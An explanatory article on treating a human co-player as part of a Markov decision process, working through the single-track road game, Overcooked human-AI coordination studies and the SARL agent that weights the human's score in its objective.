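# Modelling a human co-player inside a Markov decision process

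## How a person becomes part of an agent's environment

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of one decision-maker acting step by step in a world whose responses are partly random. It came out of operations research in the 1950s and is now the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards how to act. Many tasks involve a second decision-maker, as when a car meets another car on a narrow lane or a robot works in a kitchen next to a cook. To model such a task as an MDP, researchers usually treat the second person as part of the environment, just like the road surface. This step takes little mathematics, but it removes the person's own gains and losses from the problem, and researchers disagree about whether and how to put them back.

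### The parts of an MDP

Sutton and Barto (2018) set out the model in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the agent observes a state s and picks an action a from those available in that state. The environment responds with a new state s′ and a reward, which is a single number. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each new state. The new state and the reward may depend on the current state and action, but not on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, not on the world, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

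A policy gives the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. The agent's aim is to maximise its expected return, the sum of all rewards still to come, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward for every step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The value of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return when it starts in that state and follows that policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. If the task has a natural end, the model includes a terminal state. The process never leaves this state and yields no further reward there, so the state's value is always zero.

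The modeller chooses where the agent ends and the environment begins. The rule in Sutton and Barto is that anything the agent cannot change at will is part of its environment. By that rule, a robot's motors are part of its environment, and another person certainly is. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge, so the person is still part of the environment even if the agent can predict their actions very well.

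### The single-track road

Shapira and Azaria (2021), in *A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem*, devised a small game that shows the difficulty well. Two vehicles face each other on a road with room for only one, so one has to pull over. The board is a grid with two rows and, in their experiments, six columns. The upper row is the road, and the lower row is a verge where a player can wait but cannot move forward. The agent starts at the right end of the road and the human at the left, and each has to reach the opposite end.

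A player in the upper row can advance one column, stay, or move down. A player in the lower row can stay or move up. The players choose their moves simultaneously. If they collide, each loses 100 points and the game ends. A player who arrives earns 30 points and leaves the game, while the other plays on and can still earn 30. Players still in the game lose 1 point per step. Shapira and Azaria never define a collision formally, but their proof about equilibrium play implies that the players collide if they enter the same square, if one moves into a square where the other is staying, or if they try to swap squares.

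Suppose both advance twice and now face each other, the agent in column 4 and the human in column 3. If the human moves down, the agent drives past and arrives on its fifth move. It loses a point on each of the first four moves and gains 30 on the last, so it scores 26. The human needs two extra moves to go down and back up, arrives on move seven, and scores 24. If the agent moves down instead, it scores 24 and the human scores 26. If both drive on, each finishes with −102.

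These totals ignore discounting, which has little effect here. Shapira and Azaria set γ to 0.999, so 30 points that arrive ten steps late count as 29.7. A player who waited forever would lose 1/(1 − γ) = 1,000 points, the same as for ten crashes.

### Averaging over the human's actions

The full two-player form of the road game has a state s (the positions of both vehicles), an action a for the agent, an action b for the human, and joint transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, b). The agent's reward is r_A(s, a, b) and the human's is r_H(s, a, b). This model is a Markov game, the extension of the MDP that Littman (1994) proposed in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for settings with several adaptive agents.

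An MDP has no place for b. To get rid of it, the modeller needs a human model π_H(b | s), an estimate of the probability that the human takes action b in state s. (How to obtain one from data is a problem of its own.) Then the modeller averages over b, once for the transitions and once for the agent's reward:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_H(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

r(s, a) = Σ_b π_H(b | s) · r_A(s, a, b)

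The human's action no longer appears on the left-hand sides. For any s and a, the new transition probabilities still add up to 1, since they are a weighted average of distributions that each add up to 1. The result is therefore an ordinary MDP, and every method for solving MDPs applies to it. The agent never needs to randomise, because every MDP, as Littman points out, has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. A player in a Markov game, by contrast, may have to randomise so that an opponent cannot predict its actions.

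The same construction works with more than two players and outside driving. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) state it for any number of players in *Optimal Behavior Prior*. If every player's policy but one is fixed, the other players become part of the transition dynamics that the remaining player faces, and solving the resulting MDP is equivalent to finding a best response to the fixed policies. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) make the same observation about a principal who pays an agent for results. Their agent sees the offered payment before it acts, so its policy depends on both the state and the payment, but the same averaging still works. On the road the players move simultaneously, so π_H depends only on s. Ivanov and colleagues also keep the reward random, with its distribution tied to the next state, whereas the formula above averages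 it. This difference matters to someone who cares about the spread of results, but not to an agent that maximises expected return.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, applied this approach to a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks make onion soup together. They trained a model to imitate recorded human play, made it part of the game's dynamics, and trained an agent on the resulting single-player problem. They also built a second agent that planned ahead by search. Planning over everything the human might do took too much computation, so for this agent they made the human model deterministic, which leaves only one term in the average over b.

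In the road example, consider the nose-to-nose state, with the agent in column 4 and the human in column 3. Suppose, for illustration, that the human model gives probability 0.6 to pulling down, 0.3 to staying and 0.1 to advancing. The two players' actions fully determine the next state, so all the randomness in the agent's MDP comes from the human's choice. The table gives the agent's reward for each pair of actions and, in the last column, the average.

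| Agent's action | Human pulls down (0.6) | Human stays (0.3) | Human advances (0.1) | r(s, a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | −1 | −100 | −100 | −40.6 |
| Stay | −1 | −1 | −100 | −10.9 |
| Pull down | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The transitions simplify in the same way. If the agent advances, it moves with probability 0.6 to a state where it is on the road directly above the waiting human, and with probability 0.4 to a terminal crash state. The guess about whether the human will wait is now part of the environment, like the chance of skidding on ice.

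To choose well, the agent has to look beyond the immediate reward. A successful advance puts it above the waiting human, two clear moves from home, and so brings 28 points in total (two steps at −1, then 30). Ignoring the discount, advancing is worth 0.6 × 28 − 0.4 × 100 = −23.2. Pulling down brings at most 26, since the agent then needs at least five moves. If the human yields with probability p, advancing is worth 128p − 100, which beats a guaranteed 26 only when p is above 0.984. Pulling down may well be worth less than 26, since Shapira and Azaria note that two vehicles that both leave the road can both return to it and meet again. If it were worth 10, the threshold would fall to about 0.86. The best action in this state therefore depends heavily on the probability of yielding in the human model.

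### What the averaging assumes

Writing the human's policy as π_H(b | s) assumes that the human's choice depends only on the modelled state. On the road, this is doubtful if the state contains only the two players' positions. A driver who has just seen the other car edge forward will probably behave differently from one who has just seen it stop. Shapira and Azaria therefore also use a larger state that includes both players' previous positions, which gives a rough measure of velocity. Enlarging the state is the standard fix, and in principle the modeller can keep adding to it, but each addition splits the same data among more states.

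Some of what determines a person's behaviour is not in the state. Suppose half of all drivers always yield and the other half never do. A human model averaged over this population gives a 1/2 chance of yielding at every meeting, independent of earlier meetings. It therefore gives two refusals in a row from the same driver a probability of 1/4, when the true probability is 1/2, because a driver who refuses once will always refuse. An agent that relies on this model will keep assigning a 1/2 chance of yielding to a driver who never yields. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) addresses this by making the human's policy depend on a hidden variable z as well as on the state. Each value of z represents a kind of partner and defines its own MDP. The human population is then a probability distribution over z, and the agent looks for the policy with the best average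 value across these MDPs.

The averaging also assumes that the human's rule stays the same when the agent's policy changes. The human in the model may still react to what the agent does, for instance by pulling down whenever the agent is one column away. But the assumption fails if people learn that this particular agent always gives way and stop pulling down. Littman called the single-agent view "solipsistic" because other agents can only be part of the environment and "are therefore fixed in their behavior." Real people do change their behavior. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) lists this among the field's difficulties, noting that humans may adjust their own policy while they try to understand and adapt to the agent's.

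How serious this problem is depends on the setting. In the road experiments, each participant played a single game, so they could not learn the agent's habits over many encounters, though they could still draw conclusions from its first few moves. The problem is much worse for a delivery robot that passes the same residents every morning. If it begins to force its way through, the residents' behaviour from last month is poor evidence of what they will do next. The solution to an MDP is optimal only for the human model built into it, so the old policy may now be a bad one.

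### What happens to the human's reward

The two averaging formulas contain the agent's reward, r_A, but not the human's, r_H. If the human lost a million points in a collision instead of 100, or gained 50, but π_H stayed the same, the transition probabilities, rewards and optimal policy in the agent's MDP would not change. The agent would still avoid collisions, but only because it loses 100 points itself.

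In reality, a change in the human's stakes would change what people do, and a model fitted to new data would capture some of that. People who fear crashes, for example, pull over more often. But the agent uses the human's interests only to predict the human's next move. If two policies give the agent the same expected return, they rank equally in the MDP, even if one keeps the human waiting for twenty steps. If the inconsiderate policy gives the agent a tenth of a point more, it ranks higher. Once the agent arrives, its episode ends, and what happens to the human afterwards doesn't count towards the return.

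Ignoring the human's reward does no harm in some games. In Carroll and colleagues' kitchen, a delivered soup earns both cooks the same 20 points, so an agent that maximises its own reward also maximises the human's. In a zero-sum game, the human's reward is the agent's with the sign reversed. Azaria observes in *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented* that methods which assume one of these two settings don't need an explicit model of the human's goals. The road game fits neither setting, because both players want to avoid a crash but each would like the other to pull over. Shapira and Azaria (2022) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Interacting with Humans* that nearly all real encounters between people are mixed in this way, and they object to the common practice of putting human behaviour into a fixed model while ignoring what the human wants. They seem right about that, at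 least for traffic, where drivers all want to avoid accidents but have few other goals in common.

The human's outcome counts only if somebody writes it into the agent's reward. People often call this reward shaping, a term with two uses. Broadly, it covers any reward that a designer adds or alters, and Ivanov and colleagues use it this way for methods that adjust agents' rewards to align their incentives. Narrowly, it means extra reward that serves only to speed up learning and should leave the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping guarantees under certain conditions.

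Rewarding the agent when the human arrives safely is shaping in the broad sense, since the designer wants the agent to drive differently. It also fits Sutton and Barto's advice that rewards should be given for what the agent should achieve, not for how it does so. In their example, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may keep capturing them until it loses the game. Unlike capturing pieces, getting the human safely across the road is a goal in itself, unless the designer cares only about the agent's own score.

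## Maximising the agent's own score against a model of the human

A designer who cares only about the agent's score has a strong reason to leave the human's reward out. Once a human model has turned the game into an MDP, the designer can compute the best policy. If the model is accurate, no other policy has a higher expected return, including those that take the human's outcome into account. So a designer who adds the human's reward to raise the agent's own score has to believe that the human model is wrong.

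This approach also needs no theory of what people want. Shapira and Azaria worked out equilibrium strategies for the road game, meaning pairs in which neither driver gains by changing strategy alone, but only a small share of their participants followed one. A model built from observed actions doesn't require people to be rational. If drivers pull over out of politeness or by mistake, their behaviour shows up in the data and the agent can plan for it.

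### Value iteration

Value iteration finds the optimal policy by repeatedly improving a table of state values. It starts with V₀(s) = 0 for every state and then applies the same update to all states, sweep after sweep:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. In each state, the update picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted future value, using the values from the previous sweep. Each sweep shrinks the largest remaining error to at most γ times its previous size, so the values converge. The optimal policy then takes the maximising action in each state.

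On the road, the values spread backwards from the finish. After the first sweep, a state where the agent is one clear move from home has the value 30. After the second, a state two clear moves from home has the value −1 + 0.999 × 30 = 28.97. The third sweep uses this number to calculate the value of advancing in the nose-to-nose state, which is −23.2, as in the earlier calculation by hand.

Shapira and Azaria point out that other methods, such as Q-learning, which learns from simulated play, should reach the same policy if they run long enough.

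### Estimating the human model from counts

To collect data, Shapira and Azaria had people play against four scripted drivers. One always advanced, one avoided any risk of collision, one advanced unless the human was in the way, and one moved at random. For each state, they counted how often people took each action. They then smoothed the counts with Laplace's rule of succession:

P(a | s) = (count of a in s + 1) / (nₛ + number of legal actions in s)

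Here nₛ is the total number of actions people took in state s. Suppose seven drivers reached the nose-to-nose state, of whom five pulled down, two stayed and none advanced. Three actions are legal, so the estimates are 6/10, 3/10 and 1/10, the same probabilities as in the earlier example. Without smoothing, the probability of advancing would be zero, and the agent would treat staying on the road as perfectly safe. If no driver had reached the state, each action would get a probability of 1/3.

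Smoothing also means that the agent needs more evidence before it relies on people to yield. The smoothed estimate exceeds the earlier threshold of 0.984 for advancing only if at least 126 drivers have reached the state and all of them have yielded. If pulling down is worth only 10 points, twelve drivers are enough, provided they all yielded.

Adding both players' previous positions to the state, as a stand-in for velocity, makes the state space much larger. While both players are still in the game, each can be in any of 10 squares, so there are about 100 joint positions. Each player has 24 legal combinations of previous and current square, so there are at most 576 joint combinations, because collisions rule some out.

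The same data must now cover almost six times as many states. In the nose-to-nose state, each player may have arrived by advancing, staying or moving up, so the seven drivers are spread over nine possible histories. The estimated probability of yielding is 2/4 for a history with a single driver, who pulled down, and 1/3 for a history with no drivers.

The extra memory improved predictions only modestly. Shapira and Azaria used both versions of the model to predict the average scores of three of the scripted drivers. The mean error was 8.9 points with velocity and 11.0 without. These errors are large, given that the data came from games with these same drivers. Both versions predicted too low a score for the careful driver, perhaps partly because smoothing adds some risk of a crash everywhere.

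### Do models of people help? The Overcooked studies

Carroll and colleagues asked in 2019 whether an agent benefits from a model of people. The usual alternative was self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Self-play had produced excellent players of competitive games such as Go, but Carroll and colleagues argued that this success would not carry over to cooperation. An opponent's mistake in a zero-sum game can only help the agent, whereas a partner who does something unexpected in a game with a shared reward can ruin the agent's plan. In their example, an agent picks a branch of the game that is worth 8 points if the partner plays perfectly, and gets 1 point when the partner does not.

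The researchers recorded about sixteen games between pairs of people on each of five kitchen layouts. They trained one imitation model on half of the recordings, to serve as the agent's training partner, and a second on the other half, to serve as a simulated test partner. Both models used behaviour cloning, which treats predicting a person's next action as an ordinary classification problem.

They then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one of three agents. One agent had trained with the imitation model, one by self-play, and one in a small population of agents that learned together. The agent trained with the imitation model did better than both others in three layouts and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Overall, its lead was significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). But these figures exclude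 41 games, mostly ones in which people seemed to be testing or obstructing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, its lead over the self-play agent was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

Some of the failures were easy to see. In one layout, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there while the human filled the bottom one. In another, it expected players to go round the kitchen in one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way.

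Carroll and colleagues considered whether the imitation model had helped because it behaves more randomly than a self-play partner and so exposed the agent to more situations, rather than because it resembled people. They thought this unlikely, but conceded that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

Many later studies followed this idea but replaced human data with large, varied populations of simulated partners. By 2024, several groups had reported better results this way than with imitation. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* compared the two approaches with 80 people in two difficult kitchens. It also tested a generative model that produces new partners by blending the behaviour of those in its training data. The table gives average scores with human partners.

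| The agent's training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents from different random starts and training stages | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Simulated population with a bonus for varied behaviour | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Imitation model of people | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generated partners, based on the varied population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Generated partners, based on the varied population and human data | 91.1 | 93.1 |

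The result is mixed, although the paper presents it as a vindication of human data. The imitation model beat the varied population in the second kitchen but clearly lost to it in the first. Combining simulated and human data gave the highest average in both kitchens, although its lead over the imitation model in the second was not significant (p = 0.43).

More recent studies have focused on adaptation. In *CooT* (2025), 36 people played eight consecutive rounds with each agent they met. Half of them preferred the agent that adjusts to its partner based on earlier rounds, and many noticed that it improved as they played.

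In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens during training and used no human data. They had 73 people play with their agent and five other agents in two standard layouts. Their agent scored significantly higher than all the others, even though it had never trained on those layouts and most of the others had.

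However, none of those rivals had trained on human data. The 2026 result shows that an agent can work well with people it has never observed, but it does not rule out that a model of people would help. The 2024 comparison is still better evidence on whether such a model helps, and it supports using both sources.

The two cooks share every reward, which also limits what any of these studies can show about the road. In the road game and a later cleaning game, where the players' interests differ, agents that maximised only their own score did poorly with people.

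### When the human's type is unknown

If the human has a hidden type, and each type gives a different MDP, the agent doesn't know at first which MDP it is in, but it can learn this from what the human does.

Suppose that half of all drivers are yielders, who pull down with probability 0.9 when they meet another car, and the other half are pushers, who do so with probability 0.2. At first, the agent expects the human to pull down with probability 0.55. If the human refuses once, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the human is a yielder from 1/2 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8) = 1/9. The chance that the human pulls down at the next opportunity is then about 0.28, whereas a single model averaged over both types would leave it at 0.55.

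If the agent's current belief about the human's type becomes part of the state, the problem is an MDP again. The best policy may then include moves made to find out what type of driver the human is. Waiting one step lowers the agent's score by one point, but it may reveal whether the human is about to yield.

Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships*, compute a best policy for each of many types in advance. During play, the agent estimates the human's type and switches to the policy for the nearest type in its collection. They prove that an agent restricted to one fixed policy, with no memory of the human's actions, can do arbitrarily badly. They also bound the loss from a wrong estimate. If the estimated type is within a distance ε of the true one, the agent loses at most

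ε · α · r_max / (1 − γ) + I · √(2βε) · r_max / (1 − γ)²

The largest possible reward per step is r_max. The constants α and β limit how fast the rewards and the human's behaviour change with the type, and I measures how much the human's action can affect the next state. If the human has no influence, the second term is zero.

The bound confirms that the agent's loss approaches zero as the errors do, but it is too loose to have much practical use. Rewards in this setting are never negative, so the agent can never lose more than r_max / (1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.99 and I = 1, the second term of the bound alone exceeds that amount unless βε is below 0.00005.

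Ghosh and colleagues tested the method with simulated humans on a five-by-five grid. A human's type is the value they place on each of two kinds of fruit. Across 441 types, the adaptive agents had a much better worst case than any fixed policy. The heat maps of final performance come from the thousandth episode, and each episode lasts 500 steps, so the agents had plenty of time to learn. But on the road, the agent has to judge the other driver within a few moves.

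The evidence for this kind of inference with real people is encouraging but indirect. Zhang and colleagues trained their agent to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does, without giving it explicit types. They could estimate the partner's skill from the agent's internal activity, and this estimate loosely matched how much experience participants said they had. Preliminary tests for *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* supplied the type directly, by giving an agent the partner's hidden variable as an input. That agent learned faster at first, but its performance fell with further training.

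### How optimisation exploits the model's errors

The main objection to this approach is that optimisation selects for errors in the human model. A policy can get the highest predicted score because the model is wrong about how the human would respond to it.

Suppose drivers yield with probability 0.8 in many similar states, twelve drivers have passed through each state, and pulling down is worth 10 points. Advancing is really worth 128 × 0.8 − 100 = 2.4 points, so the agent should always pull down. But in about 7 per cent of these states, all twelve drivers will have yielded by chance. The smoothed estimate there is 13/15, so advancing appears to be worth 10.9 points and the agent advances. In states where the estimate is too low, the agent correctly pulls down, so those errors don't offset the loss.

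The new policy also changes which states occur. People in the road data were reacting to the scripted drivers, and an optimised agent may create situations that those drivers seldom did. The human model would have few observations of these situations, so it would assign nearly equal probabilities to the human's possible actions.

The road results fit this account. The model with velocity predicted an average score of 14.47 for the policy that value iteration derived from it, but that policy scored −5.33 with people. This error, about 20 points, was larger than the model's error for any of the six other policies that Shapira and Azaria checked. The model without velocity also made its largest error, again about 20 points, on its own optimal policy. But the samples are small. If the 446 completed games were spread evenly over the eight agents in the study, each agent played about 56, and one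 extra crash would lower an agent's average by more than two points.

The Overcooked studies provide further evidence. Carroll and colleagues' planning agent did well when it had the exact model of its simulated partner, but when it had the model trained on the other half of the recordings, it often got stuck in loops and scored little or nothing. Both agent and partner acted deterministically in that test, which probably made the result worse. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, the agent trained with an imitation model did about as well as the combined method when its partner was another imitation model. With real people in Counter Circuit, it scored 53.5, compared with 91.1 for the combined method. Tests against a simulated human can therefore miss errors that lower the agent's score with real people.

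One remedy is to collect more data. To estimate a yielding probability of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.05, a researcher needs to observe about 96 drivers in the same state, and halving the error takes four times as many. The data also have to come from the states the current agent reaches. Carroll and colleagues suggest recording people as they play with that agent, retraining the human model on those games, and repeating this as the agent changes. This would supply data from the relevant states, but they did not test it, and each round requires new participants.

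Training with varied partners has better evidence behind it, because several studies have tested the approach with people. An agent that has to do well with many partners can't rely on the quirks of one. Training with generated partners raised the score of the weakest agent in the table from 26.2 to 57.9 in the first kitchen and from 34.4 to 65.4 in the second. But generated partners can't make up for strategies missing from the original population. One population never learned to cook with tomatoes, and neither did the partners the generative model derived from it.

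*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) describes a way to search for difficult partners. A second program picks the partners with the largest regret, which is a partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. A partner that sabotages every game scores nothing even with its own copy, so sabotage does not produce a large regret.

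The remaining option is to plan cautiously. A policy's regret for a given type of human is the best achievable score against that type minus the policy's own score, and a cautious agent minimises its largest regret across types. In the fruit game of Ghosh and colleagues, the cautious agent avoided collisions but ignored the fruit, so it didn't help people who wanted fruit. The adaptive agents did better. Caution is much less of a drawback on the road, where pulling over for someone who would have yielded can lose as little as about 2 points, while driving at someone who never yields loses about 126. The careful scripted driver, which used no data, averaged −2.29 with people, slightly better than the agent that value iteration had optimised against the human model.

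## Adding the human's score because it helps the agent

Repairing a human model takes data, and playing safe makes little use of the data there are. Shapira and Azaria tried something else: they kept their imperfect model and changed what the agent maximises against it. Their socially aware reinforcement learning agent (SARL) maximises

β · u(agent) + (1 − β) · u(human)

Here u is a player's outcome, the total reward that the player collects, and the outcome weight β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 1 the agent is the self-interested planner of the last section, and with β = 0.5 it maximises the sum of the two scores. The human's reward enters the MDP through the same average over the human's actions as the agent's own:

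r(s, a) = Σ_b π_H(b | s) · [β · r_A(s, a, b) + (1 − β) · r_H(s, a, b)]

Value iteration then works as before. SARL's designers stress that it is still selfish. It counts the human's outcome only because they expect this to improve its own, so the idea should be judged by the agent's score, regardless of the human's.

In the nose-to-nose state on the road, going first earns 28 points, pulling over earns 26 and a crash loses 100. If the human yields, advancing is worth 28β + 26(1 − β) = 26 + 2β to SARL. If the human drives straight past, pulling over is worth 28 − 2β. The weight β therefore changes either value by at most 2 points. With β = 0.13, the weight SARL had in the road experiment, advancing is worth 26.26 and pulling over 27.74, so SARL should pull over even if it is certain that the human would yield. With β = 0.5, both are worth 27, and SARL has no preference about who goes first.

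Suppose instead that pulling down leads to confusion in which each player loses 16 points, which matches the earlier case where pulling down was worth only 10 to the agent. SARL should then advance if the human yields with probability above 0.885, against 0.86 for a purely selfish agent. The two thresholds are close because going first is worth only 2 points, while both players lose the same amount in a crash, so that loss counts in full at any weight. The weight has more effect on the agent's willingness to wait, since a step of waiting that delays only the agent lowers SARL's objective by 0.13 points instead of 1.

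### Why a selfish agent might gain

The first argument for SARL concerns errors in the human model. People try to do well for themselves, so when they depart from the model, they tend to do so in their own favour. Suppose the model predicts 20 points for the agent and −5 for the human under policy A, and 18 and 15 under policy B. Under A, the human has a lot to gain from doing something unexpected, and the agent may then lose its 20 points. Under B, the human has less reason to depart from the prediction. A selfish agent picks A because its own predicted score is 2 points higher, while an agent that weights both scores equally picks B, which averages 16.5 points to A's 7.5. In Azaria's account, the weighted agent behaves as though it had already allowed for these departures.

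This argument assumes that people's errors have a predictable direction, which is a strong assumption. Framing, emotion and poor self-control make people hard to predict, and the case against relying on a human model starts from this observation. A driver who advances by mistake departs from the model and gains nothing. Even a departure that benefits the human helps the agent only where their interests coincide. For example, a driver who bluffs her way through gains her 2 points at the agent's expense.

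The second argument is reciprocity. People may return favours, and they may punish a selfish agent even when doing so leaves them worse off. Similarly, an earlier advice-giving agent by Azaria and colleagues weighted both sides' preferences because people tended to ignore advice from a selfish adviser. Reciprocity would matter even if the human model fitted the old data perfectly, because a more generous agent would change how people behave.

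People reciprocate with machines, but less reliably than with each other. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023), an online experiment with 1,198 participants, people reciprocated much more strongly when they knew that a human would receive the machine's earnings. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments in which people became more selfish when some of the other players were artificial, and tried to exploit them. This tendency differs between countries, according to *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. In the road game, players mostly agreed that their partner seemed to be a computer (averages between 5.6 and 6.0 on a seven-point scale), so strong reciprocity would be surprising there.

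An agent can also be too generous. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* paired people with a new partner in each of ten rounds and told them whether that partner was a human or a large language model agent. The partners exchanged messages before choosing whether to cooperate. People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people, but significantly less often with selfish agents and with agents that almost always cooperated. Azaria similarly warns that if a self-driving car stops for anyone who seems about to cross a highway, people may start crossing highways.

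A considerate agent may also benefit because people choose it as a partner. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, had 501 people play a coin-collecting game with artificial partners. Any coin earned its collector a point, but under the original rules, taking a coin of the other player's colour lost that player two points. Some agents were trained to maximise only their own reward, and others to aim for an equal split. In the first of three studies, people rated the agents that aimed for an equal split as much warmer and preferred them as partners. They also preferred a selfish agent that made random moves half the time to one that played well. In the last study, people chose between another round with the same agent and a round alone, and their impressions of the agent predicted the choice better than their scores did. An agent that needs willing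 partners could therefore benefit from making a good impression. In the road game, however, a driver cannot choose which car to meet.

### Two formulas for the weight

Neither argument settles how much the human's outcome should count. In 2021 Shapira and Azaria set the weight at β = (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two players' total scores. Their 2022 formula also uses μ, the accuracy with which the human model predicts a single action:

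β = 1 − ρ/μ

The derivation starts from two reference values for the agent's return: H, the highest it could expect under any policy, and L, some low return. For the part of the objective that concerns the agent's own score, Shapira and Azaria assume that the agent gets μH + (1 − μ)L, so a more accurate model brings it closer to H. For the part that concerns the human's score, they assume that optimisation works perfectly, because the human will help. The agent then gets L + ρ(H − L), so it benefits in proportion to the correlation ρ.

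If the two parts are simply mixed with weights β and 1 − β, the result is a straight line in β. The best weight is then always 0 or 1, depending on whether ρ or μ is larger. But optimisation exploits the model's errors, so Shapira and Azaria let the accuracy fall as the agent becomes more selfish. In their third equation it falls from μ towards μ/2 as β goes from 0 to 1:

v = β · [(1 − β/2)μH + (1 − (1 − β/2)μ)L] + (1 − β) · [L + ρ(H − L)]

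Collecting the terms in L gives

v = L + (H − L) · [βμ(1 − β/2) + (1 − β)ρ]

and the derivative with respect to β is

dv/dβ = (H − L) · [μ(1 − β) − ρ]

This is zero when 1 − β = ρ/μ, which gives the formula. The second derivative, −μ(H − L), is negative, so the solution is a maximum. H and L do not appear in the formula, so the designer needs only the correlation and the accuracy.

The assumption that accuracy halves is a guess, and the answer depends on it. In the second equation, which Shapira and Azaria considered and rejected as less realistic, accuracy falls to zero at β = 1. The same steps then give β = (1 − ρ/μ)/2, which is half the previous value. With μ = 1, this is the 2021 formula.

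The table applies both formulas to some illustrative values.

| Correlation ρ | Accuracy μ | β, 2021 formula | β, 2022 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any above 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.13 | −0.23 |
| −0.50 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.59 |

The 2022 formula makes more sense at zero correlation. Apart from reciprocity, a selfish agent has no reason to give the human's score half the weight when that score is unrelated to its own. But the 2022 formula can produce a β outside the range from 0 to 1. When ρ is negative, β exceeds 1 and the agent would try to lower the human's score. When ρ exceeds μ, β is negative and the agent would try to lower its own score. Raising negative values of β to 0 doesn't solve the second problem, because on the road an agent with β = 0 never finishes.

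That agent also shows that the derivation overestimates how well altruism works for the agent. With ρ = 0.74 and μ = 0.85, the third equation predicts that the agent gets 74.7 per cent of the way from L to H at the recommended weight, and only slightly less, 74.0 per cent, with complete altruism (β = 0). In fact, the agent has no chance of arriving if it is completely altruistic.

The accuracy μ is also a doubtful measure. If people yield 60 per cent of the time, apparently at random, a model with the right probabilities still predicts only 60 per cent of their actions correctly. Under the formula, this low accuracy makes the agent more altruistic, although better data could not improve the model. With μ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives β = 0.5, even though no policy earns the agent more than the self-interested one when the model is right. Shapira and Azaria could reply that no model stays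 right once an agent optimises against it, but then μ has to describe how people behave with the new agent, and the designer measures μ before anyone has met that agent.

Outside these games, the units of reward are another problem. Multiplying the human's points by ten changes the weighted sum but not the correlation. The formula therefore requires both players' rewards to be on comparable scales, as they are when both have the same reward function.

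### What happened on the road

Shapira and Azaria recruited 470 people for the road game on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each played one game and then rated the agent on seven-point scales. The table gives the average scores and two of the ratings.

| Agent | Agent's score | Human's score | Aggressive | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | −2.29 | −0.86 | 3.94 | 4.23 |
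| Aggressive | −16.27 | −18.40 | 5.04 | 3.28 |
| Semi-aggressive | −60.97 | −62.11 | 4.57 | 3.21 |
| Random | −59.40 | −57.62 | 3.51 | 4.01 |
| Self-interested planner (β = 1) | −5.33 | −6.03 | 4.82 | 4.20 |
| Equal weights (β = 0.5) | −2.35 | −4.09 | 4.78 | 3.69 |
| SARL (β = 0.13) | 15.87 | 17.12 | 3.30 | 5.14 |

SARL was the only agent with a positive average score, and its lead over every other agent was significant (p < 0.01). People also scored best with it, and rated it the least aggressive, most generous and wisest of the seven agents. They found it less predictable than the self-interested planner (4.00 against 4.76).

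Most of the gap probably comes from crashes. A player scores at most 26 in a successful game and −102 or less in a crash, so SARL crashed in at most 8 per cent of its games and the self-interested planner in at most 24 per cent. If the players were spread evenly over the seven agents, each agent met about 67 people, and the 21-point gap has a standard error of roughly 8. SARL very likely did better, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 37 points.

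The results for the agent with equal weights weaken any general claim that counting the human's score helps the agent. It scored only 3 points more than the self-interested planner, well within the noise, and people rated it less generous, perhaps because it was indifferent about who goes first. The benefit appeared at only one weight, and Shapira and Azaria report no results for weights between 0.13 and 0.5.

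The results are also evidence against the first argument for SARL. The human model predicted 14.47 points for the self-interested planner, which is possible only if at most 9 per cent of games end in a crash. If people had departed from the model in their own favour, they should also have done well, but they averaged −6.03. They may have been trying to serve their own interests, but the outcome was bad for both sides.

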